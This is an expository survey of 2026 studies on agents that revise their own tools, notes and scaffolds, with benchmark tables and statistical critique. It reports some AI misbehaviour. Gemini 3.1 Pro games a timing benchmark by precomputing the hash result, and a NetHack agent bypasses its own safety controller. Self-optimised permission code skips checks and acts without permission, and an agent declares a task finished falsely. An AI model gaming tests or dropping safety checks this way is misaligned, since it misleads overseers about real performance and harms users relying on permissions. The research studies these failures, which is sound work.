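In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) ran a full carry-over test on chess, Go, Hex (a board game about connecting opposite sides) and NetHack (a long dungeon adventure). In each lineage, one model with fixed weights is both solver and editor. It inherits an inventory of Python tools, strategies and written notes, which starts empty for the board games.

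In the Hard chess condition, a round works as follows:

1. The agent plays 16 training games, each in a fresh context, against the chess program Stockfish at skill levels 1 to 8 out of 20.
2. Stockfish at level 20 grades every move the agent made, from acceptable to blunder.
3. The model reads the games, the grades and its current inventory, and proposes changes.
4. Fixed checks confirm that the files are valid and the code runs. If too many proposals fail, the old inventory stays.
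5. The resulting inventory plays 12 held-out games against levels 3 to 8 and another 12 against level 12. The editor never sees these games or their scores.

This loop doesn't test whether the new inventory improves play, so a harmful revision can persist. But because nobody picks a version for its high score, the winner's curse doesn't inflate the reported averages over fixed rounds.

The Go task uses a 5×5 board and has 20 training games, 20 held-out games of similar difficulty and 12 games against a stronger opponent. NetHack has no separate training set. Instead, the agent plays ten new games at each checkpoint, which are used first to score its inventory and then as material for the next revision.

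The chess score counts a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After 20 rounds, these models had improved the most on held-out games of similar difficulty:

| Model | Score before learning (%) | Average over checkpoints 16–20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0 | 36.9 |

Several of the other five models stayed close to their initial scores, and a few declined. Claude Opus 4.8 improved mainly in an easier chess condition, from 0% to 19.0%.

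Each starting score comes from only 12 games. If games were independent coin flips, the 95% interval around Fable's 35.8-point gain would be about ±30 points, so Fable clearly improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Much of the improvement came from using a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves. Before learning, GPT-5.6 Sol picked each move itself, and in one game it quickly lost a pawn and a knight. It wrote an engine in round 1, and by checkpoint 18 the engine was playing whole games and winning some. Claude Fable 5 also wrote an engine and kept repairing it. For example, after failing to win from winning positions, it changed how the engine treats repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw.

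Other artifacts were much narrower. Sol lost a training game after an early queen move that Stockfish graded as a mistake, and its editor added that position and move to a list of things to avoid. Two checkpoints later, the same position came up in a held-out game, and the engine played a better move. When Singh and colleagues removed the entry, later engines repeated the mistake, so the entry did change the move. But it helps only if the position recurs. Early positions can recur in held-out games because every chess game starts from the same position, so some of the held-out gain may come from remembered openings.

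### Gain per dollar of learning

Two agents can improve by the same amount at very different expense. Singh and colleagues define an agent's *plasticity* as its gain on held-out tasks per unit of learning cost. If *Sₜ* is the held-out score at checkpoint *t* and *Cₜ* is the total cost of learning up to then,

$$P_T = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}.$$

The cost covers the model calls for playing the training games and revising the inventory, including rejected revisions. It excludes held-out games because the agent doesn't learn from them.

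This ratio falls whenever an agent continues to spend money after it has stopped improving. Singh and colleagues therefore fit a curve that rises and levels off,

$$\hat S(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h},$$

where *A* is the total rise, *C*₅₀ is the cost of getting halfway, and *h* controls how steep the curve is. They then measure plasticity at *C*\*, the cost of the first checkpoint where the curve has completed 90% of its rise:

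$$P^{\text{sat}} = \frac{\hat S(C^*) - S_0}{C^*}.$$

Suppose the curve rises by 40 points, reaches half of that rise at *C*₅₀ = $100, and has *h* = 2. It reaches 90% of the rise at *C* = 9^(1/*h*) × *C*₅₀ = $300. The gain at that point is 36 points, so the plasticity is 120 points per $1,000. If the agent kept learning until it had spent $900, the simple ratio of gain to cost would fall to about 44 points per $1,000.

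Singh and colleagues set plasticity to zero if the fitted gain at the 90% point is below 10 percentage points. If the curve hasn't reached that point by the last checkpoint, they extrapolate it to at most three times the final cost.

Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Claude Opus 5 gained 233, Claude Fable 5 gained 57 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 14. Fable nevertheless reached the highest score. A developer with a small learning budget might prefer Sol, while one who cares only about the final agent would choose Fable. The ranking also depends on what providers charge, because halving a model's price would double its measured plasticity even if it learned the same things.

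### Stronger opponents and a longer game

In chess, gains against the level-12 opponent were generally smaller or less consistent. This need not mean that the artifacts overfit. Under Elo, the standard chess rating system, the expected score of a player rated *D* points below its opponent is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}.$$

If an agent improves by 200 rating points, its expected score against an opponent initially rated 100 points above it rises from 36% to 64%. Against an opponent initially 500 points above it, the same improvement raises its expected score only from 5% to 15%. A dozen games against each opponent would probably reveal only the larger gain.

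Results in the other board games are more encouraging. In Go, Claude Fable 5 rose from 20% to 80% on held-out games of similar difficulty and from 0% to 50% against the stronger opponent. In Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 40% to 77.5% on the held-out games and gained more against the stronger opponent, rising from 28.1% to 78.1%. However, each of these tests stayed within one game, and nobody gave the chess inventory to an agent playing Go.

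NetHack is a much longer game in which the player sees only part of the dungeon. Singh and colleagues followed six models for 40 rounds, starting from their standard coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The scores are mean game points:

| Model | Checkpoints 0–2 | Checkpoints 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 680 | about 800 |
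| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 700 | about 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 570 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 210 | about 120 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 shows a reliable rise. Sol, which learned most cheaply in the board games, got worse.

Easier games probably don't explain Opus 5.5's tripled score. The games change at every checkpoint, but all six models play the same ten games at each one, and the other five models barely improved. Luck in a few games is harder to rule out. Each model has only one lineage, and at checkpoint 10, three games accounted for 69% of Opus 5.5's points. Over the remaining checkpoints, its mean ranged from 3,518 to 16,689.

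One of its retained changes concerns prayer, which heals a character in serious trouble but is dangerous at other times. The agent had written a controller that refuses risky prayers. In an early game it bypassed the controller, prayed by sending raw keystrokes and died. The editor then added a rule to pray only through the controller. At checkpoint 10 the agent waited until the controller allowed a prayer, recovered all its health and went on to score 25,822. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the controller and died.

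The amount of code doesn't explain why Opus 5.5 did better. At checkpoint 10, Opus 5.5 had 2,713 lines of tools, while Claude Opus 5 had 8,237 and scored about a fifth as much on the same games.

### Whether agents use what they keep

To find out where learning breaks down, Singh and colleagues sorted the bad moves in the board games by what the inventory contained at the time:

- **Artifact absent.** Nothing in the inventory addressed the problem.
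- **Artifact unused.** Something did address it, but the agent didn't use it.
- **Artifact used, failure remained.** The agent used a suitable artifact and still made the bad move.

An agent that fails a task because it has no suitable artifact needs to learn more. If it has one but doesn't use it, it needs better retrieval or clearer instructions. If it uses the artifact and still fails, the artifact may be poor, or the agent may be applying it badly.

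Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the labels after the games, and software accepted a claim of use only if the logs showed that the agent had run or read the artifact. Separately, it judged reuse on every move where at least one artifact was relevant, about 98% of chess moves after the start. Over both chess conditions, the models left their artifacts unused on these shares of such moves:

| Model | Relevant chess moves without artifact use |
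|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2–6% |

Models that reused their artifacts more tended to improve more. But Claude Opus 4.8 used its artifacts about as often as Claude Fable 5 and improved far less, so frequent use is not enough for a large improvement.

Among the four frequent users, 83–99% of the remaining failures happened while an artifact was in use. These models used an artifact on at least 94% of relevant moves, so most of their failures would fall on those moves even if the artifacts had no effect on errors. The number of failures per relevant move, about 0.16 for the frequent users and 0.38 for the others, is more informative.

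Reuse can rise while results get worse. In Go, the share of relevant moves on which Claude Opus 4.8 used an artifact without an identified failure rose from 59–65% to 93%, but its held-out score fell from 40% at the start to 10–25% over checkpoints 15 to 20. Perhaps the artifacts prevented ordinary errors but not mistakes on the few moves that decided the game. An agent can also use its artifacts less often even if the inventory stays the same. In Hard chess, GPT-5.5 used its artifacts on nearly every relevant move at checkpoints 2 to 8, but on at most half of relevant moves afterwards, when it had the same inventory.

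Singh and colleagues stress that this analysis is observational. A better player may both write better tools and use them more often, so the link between reuse and improvement doesn't prove that reuse caused the gains. Removing artifacts, replacing them or forcing the agent to use them would test directly whether it did.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of experience from that of extra computation. Each lineage gets 20 sessions to write and improve its tools, and a model that already knows how chess engines work might write a good one without seeing any games. The experiments lack a control in which the editor has the same budget but gets no feedback from play. If that editor did equally well, the inventory would still be a useful retained change, but the agent would not have learned it from experience.

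### Erasing experience

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of experience by removing it. Seven models were given 36 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a machine-learning model, with 2 to 12 hours per task. A verifier scored the solutions from 0 to 1 relative to the starting code and an expert's solution.

Near the midpoint of a run, Li and colleagues continued the same unfinished solution with two agents. One agent kept everything it had learned, while the other restarted with an empty context and no saved notes. They also removed the comments from the restarted agent's code, because some models record their findings there. The researchers then compared the next version each agent committed. Later versions would be less informative because the restarted agent could rediscover what it had lost.

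On the 32 tasks in the comparison, six of the seven models did better with their experience. Their gains ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 0.013 on average, although experience helped it on 17 tasks and hurt it on 10. In a few of its runs, the agent with experience committed an incomplete version that scored zero.

This result shows that agents benefit from remembering failed approaches and useful settings while they work on a problem, but it doesn't show that the memory would help with the next problem. It also doesn't measure the benefit of anything the agent had already built into the solution, since both agents kept the code.

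To study carry-over between tasks, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best run on one of four source tasks. It then attempted other tasks from the same category with only that file. The table shows the change in average score over 19 target tasks, with three runs of each:

| Model | Change with lessons |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 |
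| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 |

DeepSeek's lessons were to check constraints, verify its work and undo changes that failed. Without them, 13 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did. Raising those 13 runs to an average score of 0.41 would account for the whole gain. The lessons may therefore have helped more by preventing failed submissions than by improving DeepSeek's ideas.

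Specific lessons from the source task could mislead an agent on a new one. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching trick from its source task to inputs that rarely repeated, so the cache only added work.

The choice of tasks probably inflates all of these changes somewhat. Li and colleagues kept only target tasks on which every model had room to improve in the runs without lessons, then used those same runs as the baseline. Some tasks will have qualified because of unlucky runs, and their scores would tend to rise on a second try even without lessons.

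In a third experiment, Li and colleagues kept changes to the scaffold itself. Claude Opus 4.8 edited LongCat-2.0's scaffold for four rounds, using three tasks on optimising computer systems. The final scaffold included instructions to find out what the verifier rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore the best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other tasks in that category. There was no clear gain on unrelated categories, even though the advice sounds general.

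### Forgetting as the collection grows

An agent that keeps adding tools and skills has more to search through on every task, including tasks it could already solve. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* measures this burden. Ke and colleagues begin with the most commonly needed tools, skills or specialist agents and add the rarer ones in stages. The old tasks stay the same, and everything they require remains available.

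In the main forgetting test, a new agent starts at each stage with no memory of earlier stages, so any systematic loss on old tasks must come from the larger collection. The developers, rather than the agent, supply the additions, but a collection written by the agent could cause the same problem.

Ke and colleagues summarise the largest relative losses on earlier tasks as 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for skills and 34.7% for specialist agents. Their opening figure gives 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, so the sizes are uncertain, but specialist agents have the largest loss in both sets. Codex solved only 4–9% of tasks with the full pools of specialists, so even a relative loss of a third is probably a few percentage points.

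Agents may lose earlier abilities because of how the lead agent assigns work to specialists. In the logs of tasks it could no longer solve, the lead agent had often stopped calling specialists that it had used successfully before. Calls to irrelevant new specialists were a smaller problem.

A larger collection sometimes helps. On a set of simulated office tasks, an agent solved 26.0% with only the required tools and 30.2% with all the tools released so far, though its token use nearly tripled. Adding skills made little difference, perhaps because the agents rarely opened them. At the final stage, systems built on GPT-5 used almost none of the available skills.

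Ke and colleagues also let agents carry their own memories, instructions or code changes from stage to stage. On the office tasks with a growing set of tools, the memory system MemToolAgent raised the success rate from 30.2% to 38.6%. On a second benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, most methods did no better than an agent without memory.

Results for two of those methods, GEPA, which rewrites an agent's instructions, and Meta-Harness, which rewrites its code, also show that retention and new learning can conflict. On Agents' Last Exam with growing tools, both methods improved performance on earlier tasks. But revising the scaffold with practice tasks from a new stage lowered the held-out score for that stage, by a relative 28.5% with GEPA and 11.1% with Meta-Harness. Agents solve only about 7 of the 63 tasks in this test, so each drop may reflect only one or two tasks.

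### Faults that survive selection

An inherited artifact can also pass on a mistake. In *Agent Plasticity*, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes lost chess games by using up its 64 model calls. By checkpoint 20, its notes included an instruction to save calls by playing the first move in the list of legal moves. It did so on 65% of held-out moves, and in one game this lost a knight and then allowed checkmate.

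GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. It had recorded the right lesson in its notes and code checks, which ruled out an early knight capture that loses material. But it consulted an older opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, before running those checks, so it kept playing the capture.

Some inherited faults raise the score. In the lessons experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned a technique it called "semantic mocking". On a later task, speeding up the SHA-256 hash function, it computed the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored result during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although the hash function was no faster. Its average change in best score over all 19 tasks was only +0.003, and would have been about −0.03 without this task.

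A retained change can also be correct when the agent adopts it and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with programs that must check permission before acting. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed HarnessCompass.) The initial program makes a full check every time. An editor can reduce the checking by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes, and this shortcut passes every initial test.

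After four generations, the researchers introduced a new rule that let someone withdraw permission elsewhere without changing the token. The initial program still worked, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised now acted without permission. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, while those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

What happened next depended on which programs the loop tested again. Over 72 histories, 24 from each editor, Zhang and colleagues varied whether the program being edited and the program in use had to pass the updated tests:

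| Programs that must pass the updated tests | Unsafe at the end, updated tests | Unsafe at the end, new combinations of events |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program being edited | 22 | 23 |
| Only the program in use | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Testing only the program being edited gave the editor a safe starting point, but the unsafe program stayed in use because of an old high score.

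The same thing happened with archive and selection code from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 histories, an unsafe program stayed on top through 100 edits because of old scores, although every affected archive contained a correct program. When the researchers refreshed the scores after 20 edits and continued to 60, all 48 histories ended with a fully correct program on the updated tests. New combinations of events still exposed three unsafe programs, compared with 25 when the loop kept its old scores.

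A gate that rejects bad edits doesn't help if the current program is already bad. In 14 of 84 trials that started from failed programs, the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. The usual rule is to keep the current program when the repairs fail, which left an unsafe program running in all 14. Returning to the initial program restored safety every time, because that program still passed. If no known program passes, the safe choice is to pause.

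Recovery also depends on which version of the program the editor starts from. After six generations, 14 of 42 failed programs were still unsafe when the editor worked from the current version, compared with one when it worked from the initial version. Starting from the initial version helped Qwen3 Coder most, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs either way. An editor that starts from the failed program may preserve its faulty shortcut while changing the code around it.

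These safeguards didn't cancel the benefit of optimisation. In a separate study of 288 sets of matched runs, full testing and returning to an earlier valid program when necessary each ended with fully correct programs, which cut the cost of running the service by more than 43% on average. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which a heavily used program can recover but a short-lived one may not. All the tasks concern permissions. The researchers supplied both the rules and the tests, whereas an agent in ordinary use would first have to notice that the rules had changed.

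## Separating the change from the model that writes it and the model that uses it

In the permissions experiment, the same loop went wrong in different ways depending on which model wrote the edits. An edit's effect also depends on the model that uses it. A-EVO-Lab's *The model is not the bottleneck. The harness is* describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a short skill and a reminder to check its work before finishing. On 21 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks with unstable results, its pass rate rose from 33% to 67%. Opus 4.6 could already test its own work but often didn't on long tasks. A model that can't write a useful test would probably gain much less from the same reminder.

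A model upgrade in the middle of a project adds another possible source. Write *M*₀ and *M*₁ for the old and new solver, *C*₀ and *C*₁ for the original and edited scaffold, and leave the tasks and budget out of the notation because they stay the same. The total rise is then

$$S(M_1,C_1)-S(M_0,C_0)=\big[S(M_1,C_0)-S(M_0,C_0)\big]+\big[S(M_0,C_1)-S(M_0,C_0)\big]+I,$$

where *I* is the interaction, the part that appears only when both change. Say the old model scores 50% with the original scaffold and 55% with the edited one, and the new model scores 60% and 72%. The 22-point rise is 10 points from the model, 5 from the scaffold and 7 from the combination. A team that ran only the first and last versions can't work out any of this.

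### Reading a crossed design

A *crossed design* extends this to several editors and solvers. Each editor writes its own scaffold, and every solver runs every scaffold as well as the original. The tasks, budget, feedback and prompts stay fixed. These scores are invented:

| Scaffold | Weak solver | Middle solver | Strong solver | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 40% | 70% | – |
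| Written by the small editor | 12% | 50% | 73% | 5 points |
| Written by the large editor | 12% | 56% | 73% | 7 points |

The editor effect is the difference between the two editors' average gains, 2 points. The solver effect is the difference among the solvers' gains, averaged over the two editors, which are 2 points for the weak solver, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strong one. The strong solver has the highest scores throughout, but it already scored highest before any edits.

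The large editor's advantage averages 2 points across the three solvers, but it is 6 points with the middle solver and zero with the weak and strong ones. This difference is the interaction between editor and solver. If the researchers had tested only the weak and strong solvers, they would have concluded that the editors were equally good.

### Seven editors and six solvers

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a partly crossed experiment. Six models served as both editors and solvers: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. A seventh, the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, served only as an editor. The experiment paired all seven editors with three of the solvers (Opus, Sonnet and Qwen3-235B), and all six solvers with the same three models as editors. The tasks were the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, 500 tool-use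 tasks from MCP-Atlas and 86 tasks from SkillsBench, which covers eleven kinds of work.

The solver attempts a batch of tasks, and the editor receives the traces, outputs, scores and grader feedback. On SWE-bench and SkillsBench the editor can only write skills, which are files of reusable instructions. On MCP-Atlas it can also rewrite the solver's standing prompt and add to the solver's memory. The solver then attempts the next batch with the updated scaffold. Each task counts toward the results once, before the editor sees its trace, so an edit can't raise the score on the task that prompted it.

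The team swapped the editor models but not the finished scaffolds. Each editor-solver pair evolved its own scaffold from the same starting point, so the solver both supplied the evidence for the edits and used them. A solver might therefore gain little because it follows instructions badly, or because its failures give the editor little useful evidence.

Averaged over the three solvers, the best and worst editors were close together. The last column is an added estimate of the gap that luck alone would produce between seven equal editors:

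| Benchmark | Best editor's gain | Worst editor's gain | Gap | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.2 (Qwen3-235B) | 5.9 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 2.3 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | 3.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.6 (Qwen3-235B) | 3.1 | 1.6 to 3.3 |
| SkillsBench | 3.8 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.7 (Qwen3-32B) | 3.1 | 3.3 to 6.5 |

Lin, Wu and colleagues conclude that the ability to write useful updates is "flat in base capability", meaning it doesn't rise with a model's own score on the tasks. On a SkillsBench task about counting events in a data stream, the solver, Opus 4.6, scored 0.67 without a skill and 1.0 with a skill written by either the 9-billion-parameter model or Opus itself. Both skills prescribed the same five steps, including one that the solver had previously left out.

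### Could weak measurement make the editors look equal?

Random noise makes equal editors look different, so it can't explain why the gaps are small. The upper figures in the last column assume one independent coin flip per task. The lower figures assume half that noise, which is closer to what is seen in repeated runs on SWE-bench. A very large true difference between editors would have produced wider gaps.

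Noise can change the order, though. The 9-billion-parameter model ranks first on SkillsBench with 57 successes out of 258, against 53 for Opus. The paper describes five trials per SkillsBench task, which would reduce the noise, but all its published scores are whole numbers of tasks out of 86, as they would be with a single result per task. So the evidence that model size doesn't predict an editor's rank is weaker than the evidence that the gaps are small.

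The experiment would also understate a real difference between editors. The score covers the whole stream of tasks, including the early ones that the solver attempted with almost no edits. If the scaffold's benefit grows steadily from zero, the reported gain is about half of the final scaffold's gain, and the reported gaps between editors shrink by about half too. Like the strong solver in the invented table, two of the three solvers also gained little from any editor's changes on SWE-bench.

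The editors differ more on MCP-Atlas when all six solvers are included. On average, Opus's edits raised scores by 3.8 points, Sonnet's by 2.1 and Qwen3-235B's by 0.1. Every solver did better with Opus's edits than with Qwen3-235B's, by 1.4 to 5.9 points. The average difference is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 based on the spread across the six solvers. Choosing the best and worst editors after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but these two are unlikely to be equally good on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-bench, Qwen3-235B's edits were 1.2 points better than Opus's on average. The choice of editor can therefore matter, even though a model's general ability is a poor guide to which editor will do best.

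### Which solvers benefit

For each solver, Lin, Wu and colleagues report the best gain with any of the three editors. That brings back the winner's curse, so the table also gives the average over the editors. Gains are in percentage points:

| Solver | SWE-bench, original score | SWE-bench, average (best) | MCP-Atlas, average (best) | SkillsBench, average (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.3 (4.4) | 0.2 (1.0) | 4.3 (5.8) |
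| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 17.9 (19.3) | 1.6 (4.3) | −0.4 (1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 12.7 (15.8) | 4.0 (7.0) | 6.2 (7.0) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 0.3 (2.4) | 0.9 (3.6) | 12.4 (15.1) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.7 (2.8) | 2.7 (3.2) | 0.8 (3.5) |
| Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.4 (2.6) | 2.5 (3.6) | 4.7 (5.8) |

The paper's second finding is that mid-strength solvers benefit most. This is clear on SWE-bench, where the effect is far too large to be noise. On MCP-Atlas, the averages show no convincing peak. On SkillsBench, Haiku gained the most, but Qwen3-235B gained nothing despite starting from almost the same score.

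Strong solvers have less room to improve, but weak ones have plenty, so the researchers checked whether weak solvers used the skills. The same question arose about the artifacts in the chess experiments. On SkillsBench, Opus loaded at least one skill in 96% of its attempts and Qwen3-32B in 25%. According to a judge model that wasn't shown the solvers' names, Opus followed the skills it loaded 76% of the time and Qwen3-32B 14%. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence also fell during an attempt, from 0.52 to 0.13 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.89 to 0.80 for Opus.

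Some of this comes from the scaffold. In one task Qwen3-32B named the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger command, which the environment rejected. A more tolerant parser would have fixed the problem, but the editors weren't allowed to change that part of the scaffold. In another task the loaded skill listed fallback methods for turning text into speech. The solver tried the first method, got an error, and declared the task finished without trying the others.

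Lin, Wu and colleagues advise developers to spend money on the solver before the editor, because the final score varies far more with the solver. That is good advice for someone who wants the highest score, but the final score does little to show where the *gain* came from, since a strong solver also scores well with the original scaffold.

### When editors can rewrite the whole program

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences between editors. Each of its four benchmarks has one fixed solver and a simple starting scaffold written in Python. The editor may change almost any of the code. It can run the solver on development tasks, where it sees full traces, and on validation tasks, where it sees only the average score. It can make up to four complete passes over each set. It then chooses one version, which a separate server runs three times on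 hidden test tasks.

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the nominated version achieves:

$$g = \frac{S_{\text{final}} - S_{\text{start}}}{1 - S_{\text{start}}}.$$

These are the averages of two searches per editor, with all editors working through the same coding tool:

| Editor | OfficeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
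| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

OfficeQA is a set of questions about documents. Its starting scaffold scores 34.1%, so Opus 5's versions reach about 76% and Terra's about 43%. The middle of the ranking is uncertain, because Kimi's two OfficeQA searches produced gains of 0.23 and 0.59. But Opus 5's worst search (0.60) was far better than Terra's best (0.27). Across all the benchmarks, changing the editor model changed the gain by 0.142 on average, while changing the coding tool it used changed the gain by 0.079. Newer editors also did better, with OfficeQA gains rising from 0.03 to 0.49 over five successive GPT releases.

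The two experiments most likely disagree because they set different tasks. Turning a batch of supplied traces into a page of advice may be easy enough that a small model does it about as well as a large one. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the editor has to decide what to test, change a working program without breaking it, and tell a real improvement from a lucky score. Ursekar and colleagues also chose solvers and starting scaffolds that left plenty of room for improvement. They didn't limit the editor's own computation, so a stronger editor may have done better partly by working longer. They also used only one solver per benchmark, so it is unknown whether Opus 5's scaffolds would help other solvers as much.

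### Training the editor

In *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training one particular editor made a large difference. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the permissions experiment.) The method starts from a completed search by Meta-Harness, which produces one scaffold for a whole benchmark. A model condenses the successes and failures of that search into a playbook of editing strategies. The team then trains the editor, Qwen3.5-9B, to use the playbook. For each training task, the editor writes several patches, the solver runs with each one, and training raises the probability of the patches that did better than the others. On a new task, the editor reads the task, the scaffold's code and the playbook, then writes one patch before the solver begins.

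With Claude Haiku 4.5 as solver, they ran each version three times on 50 held-out issues from Python repositories:

| Editor | Playbook | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (Meta-Harness scaffold as it is) | – | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | No | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | Yes | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | No | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | Yes | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained | Yes | 55.3% |
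| Claude Opus 4.6, untrained | Yes | 61.3% |

Neither the training nor the playbook helped by itself. The interaction between them is 64.0 − 49.3 − 50.0 + 51.3 = 16.0 points, which is more than the improvement over the Meta-Harness scaffold. The trained editor's lead over Opus is only four successes in 150 attempts, which may be luck, but its 14-point lead over the untrained editor probably isn't.

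This doesn't directly contradict the flat finding. Lin, Wu and colleagues compared general-purpose models without special training as editors, and those editors wrote advice for all later tasks. The *Turbo Harness* editor writes for a single task it has already read. A strong editor could put part of the solution into the patch, so the result would partly reflect the editor's own skill at repairing software. Running Opus without the playbook would help show how much of its 61.3% came from the recorded strategies.

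The starting points also differ. An empty collection of skills leaves easy lessons for any editor to write down, whereas Meta-Harness already included some of them. Still, the untrained editors in *Turbo Harness* rank in the order their general ability would suggest, from 50.0% to 61.3%, which at least limits how far the finding that results vary little across editors extends.

Only part of this gain fits the definition of a retained change. The playbook and the benchmark-wide scaffold persist, but each patch lasts only for its task, and the training changed the editor's weights. Zhang and colleagues also built a new playbook and trained a new editor for each combination of benchmark and solver, and drew the training and test issues from the same 25 repositories, so it is unclear whether a trained editor helps a solver or a repository it has never worked with.

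### Agentic Harness Engineering

To find out whether edits depend on the model they were written for, developers can freeze a finished scaffold and give it to other models. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, did this with AHE, the system that Wang and colleagues later tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1. (This is a different team from Lin, Wu and colleagues.)

AHE starts from a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. GPT-5.4 fills every role. It attempts each task at least twice per round as the solver, writes a report on every task as the debugger, and changes the scaffold's files as the editor. With each edit, it predicts which tasks the edit will fix and which it might break, and the loop undoes edits that the next round's results don't support. After ten rounds on all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, pass@1 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, a human-designed scaffold,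 scored 71.9%.

The final figure is the best score from ten rounds of a single search, measured on the same tasks that guided the edits. If each task had two attempts, the score rose from 124 to 137 successes out of 178. Assuming again that the noise is either as large as in coin flips or half that, the best of ten equally good scaffolds would score 2.5 to 5 points above their true level, so luck could account for a good part of the 7.3-point gain.

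An add-one ablation put each kind of edit into the original scaffold separately:

| Scaffold | Pass@1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | – |
| Memory only (12 lessons) | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware only (control code, such as a forced final check) | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All of them | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three positive effects add up to 11.1 points, more than the whole gain, and Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest that several edits trigger the same checks, so combining them wastes time. That is plausible, but a change of 2.3 points is only four attempts out of 178, so the middleware and prompt effects could both be zero. The researchers also argue that factual structure carries over to new settings while written strategy doesn't. The ablation can't show this, because it used the original tasks and model throughout. Also,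 the most effective component, memory, consists of written lessons.

The editor's predictions give some independent evidence that its edits had their intended effects. About 34% of the tasks it predicted would be fixed were fixed in the next round, compared with 6.5% for random guesses. But the random guesses include tasks the agent already solves. If about 30% of tasks are failing, guessing only among those would be right about 22% of the time, and the editor would still beat chance, though by a smaller margin. It predicted only 11% of the tasks that got worse.

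### What transfer between models shows

Lin, Liu and colleagues then ran the original and final scaffolds with other models and on another benchmark, without further edits:

| Solver | Tasks | Original | Evolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 61.8% | +10.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 62.5% | +6.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.5% | 41.6% | +5.1 |
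| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Verified | 75.2% | 75.6% | +0.4 |

Nobody used the three new models' scores to choose the scaffold, so luck in that choice didn't inflate their results. Their average gain is 7.2 points, with a standard error of about 3 points even if each task had two attempts and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The edits therefore don't depend on a quirk of GPT-5.4. Yet GPT-5.4 itself gained only 2.3 points when it ran with either more or less reasoning than during the search. Lin, Liu and colleagues attribute this to time limits that suited the original setting, but a lucky score in that setting would produce the same pattern.

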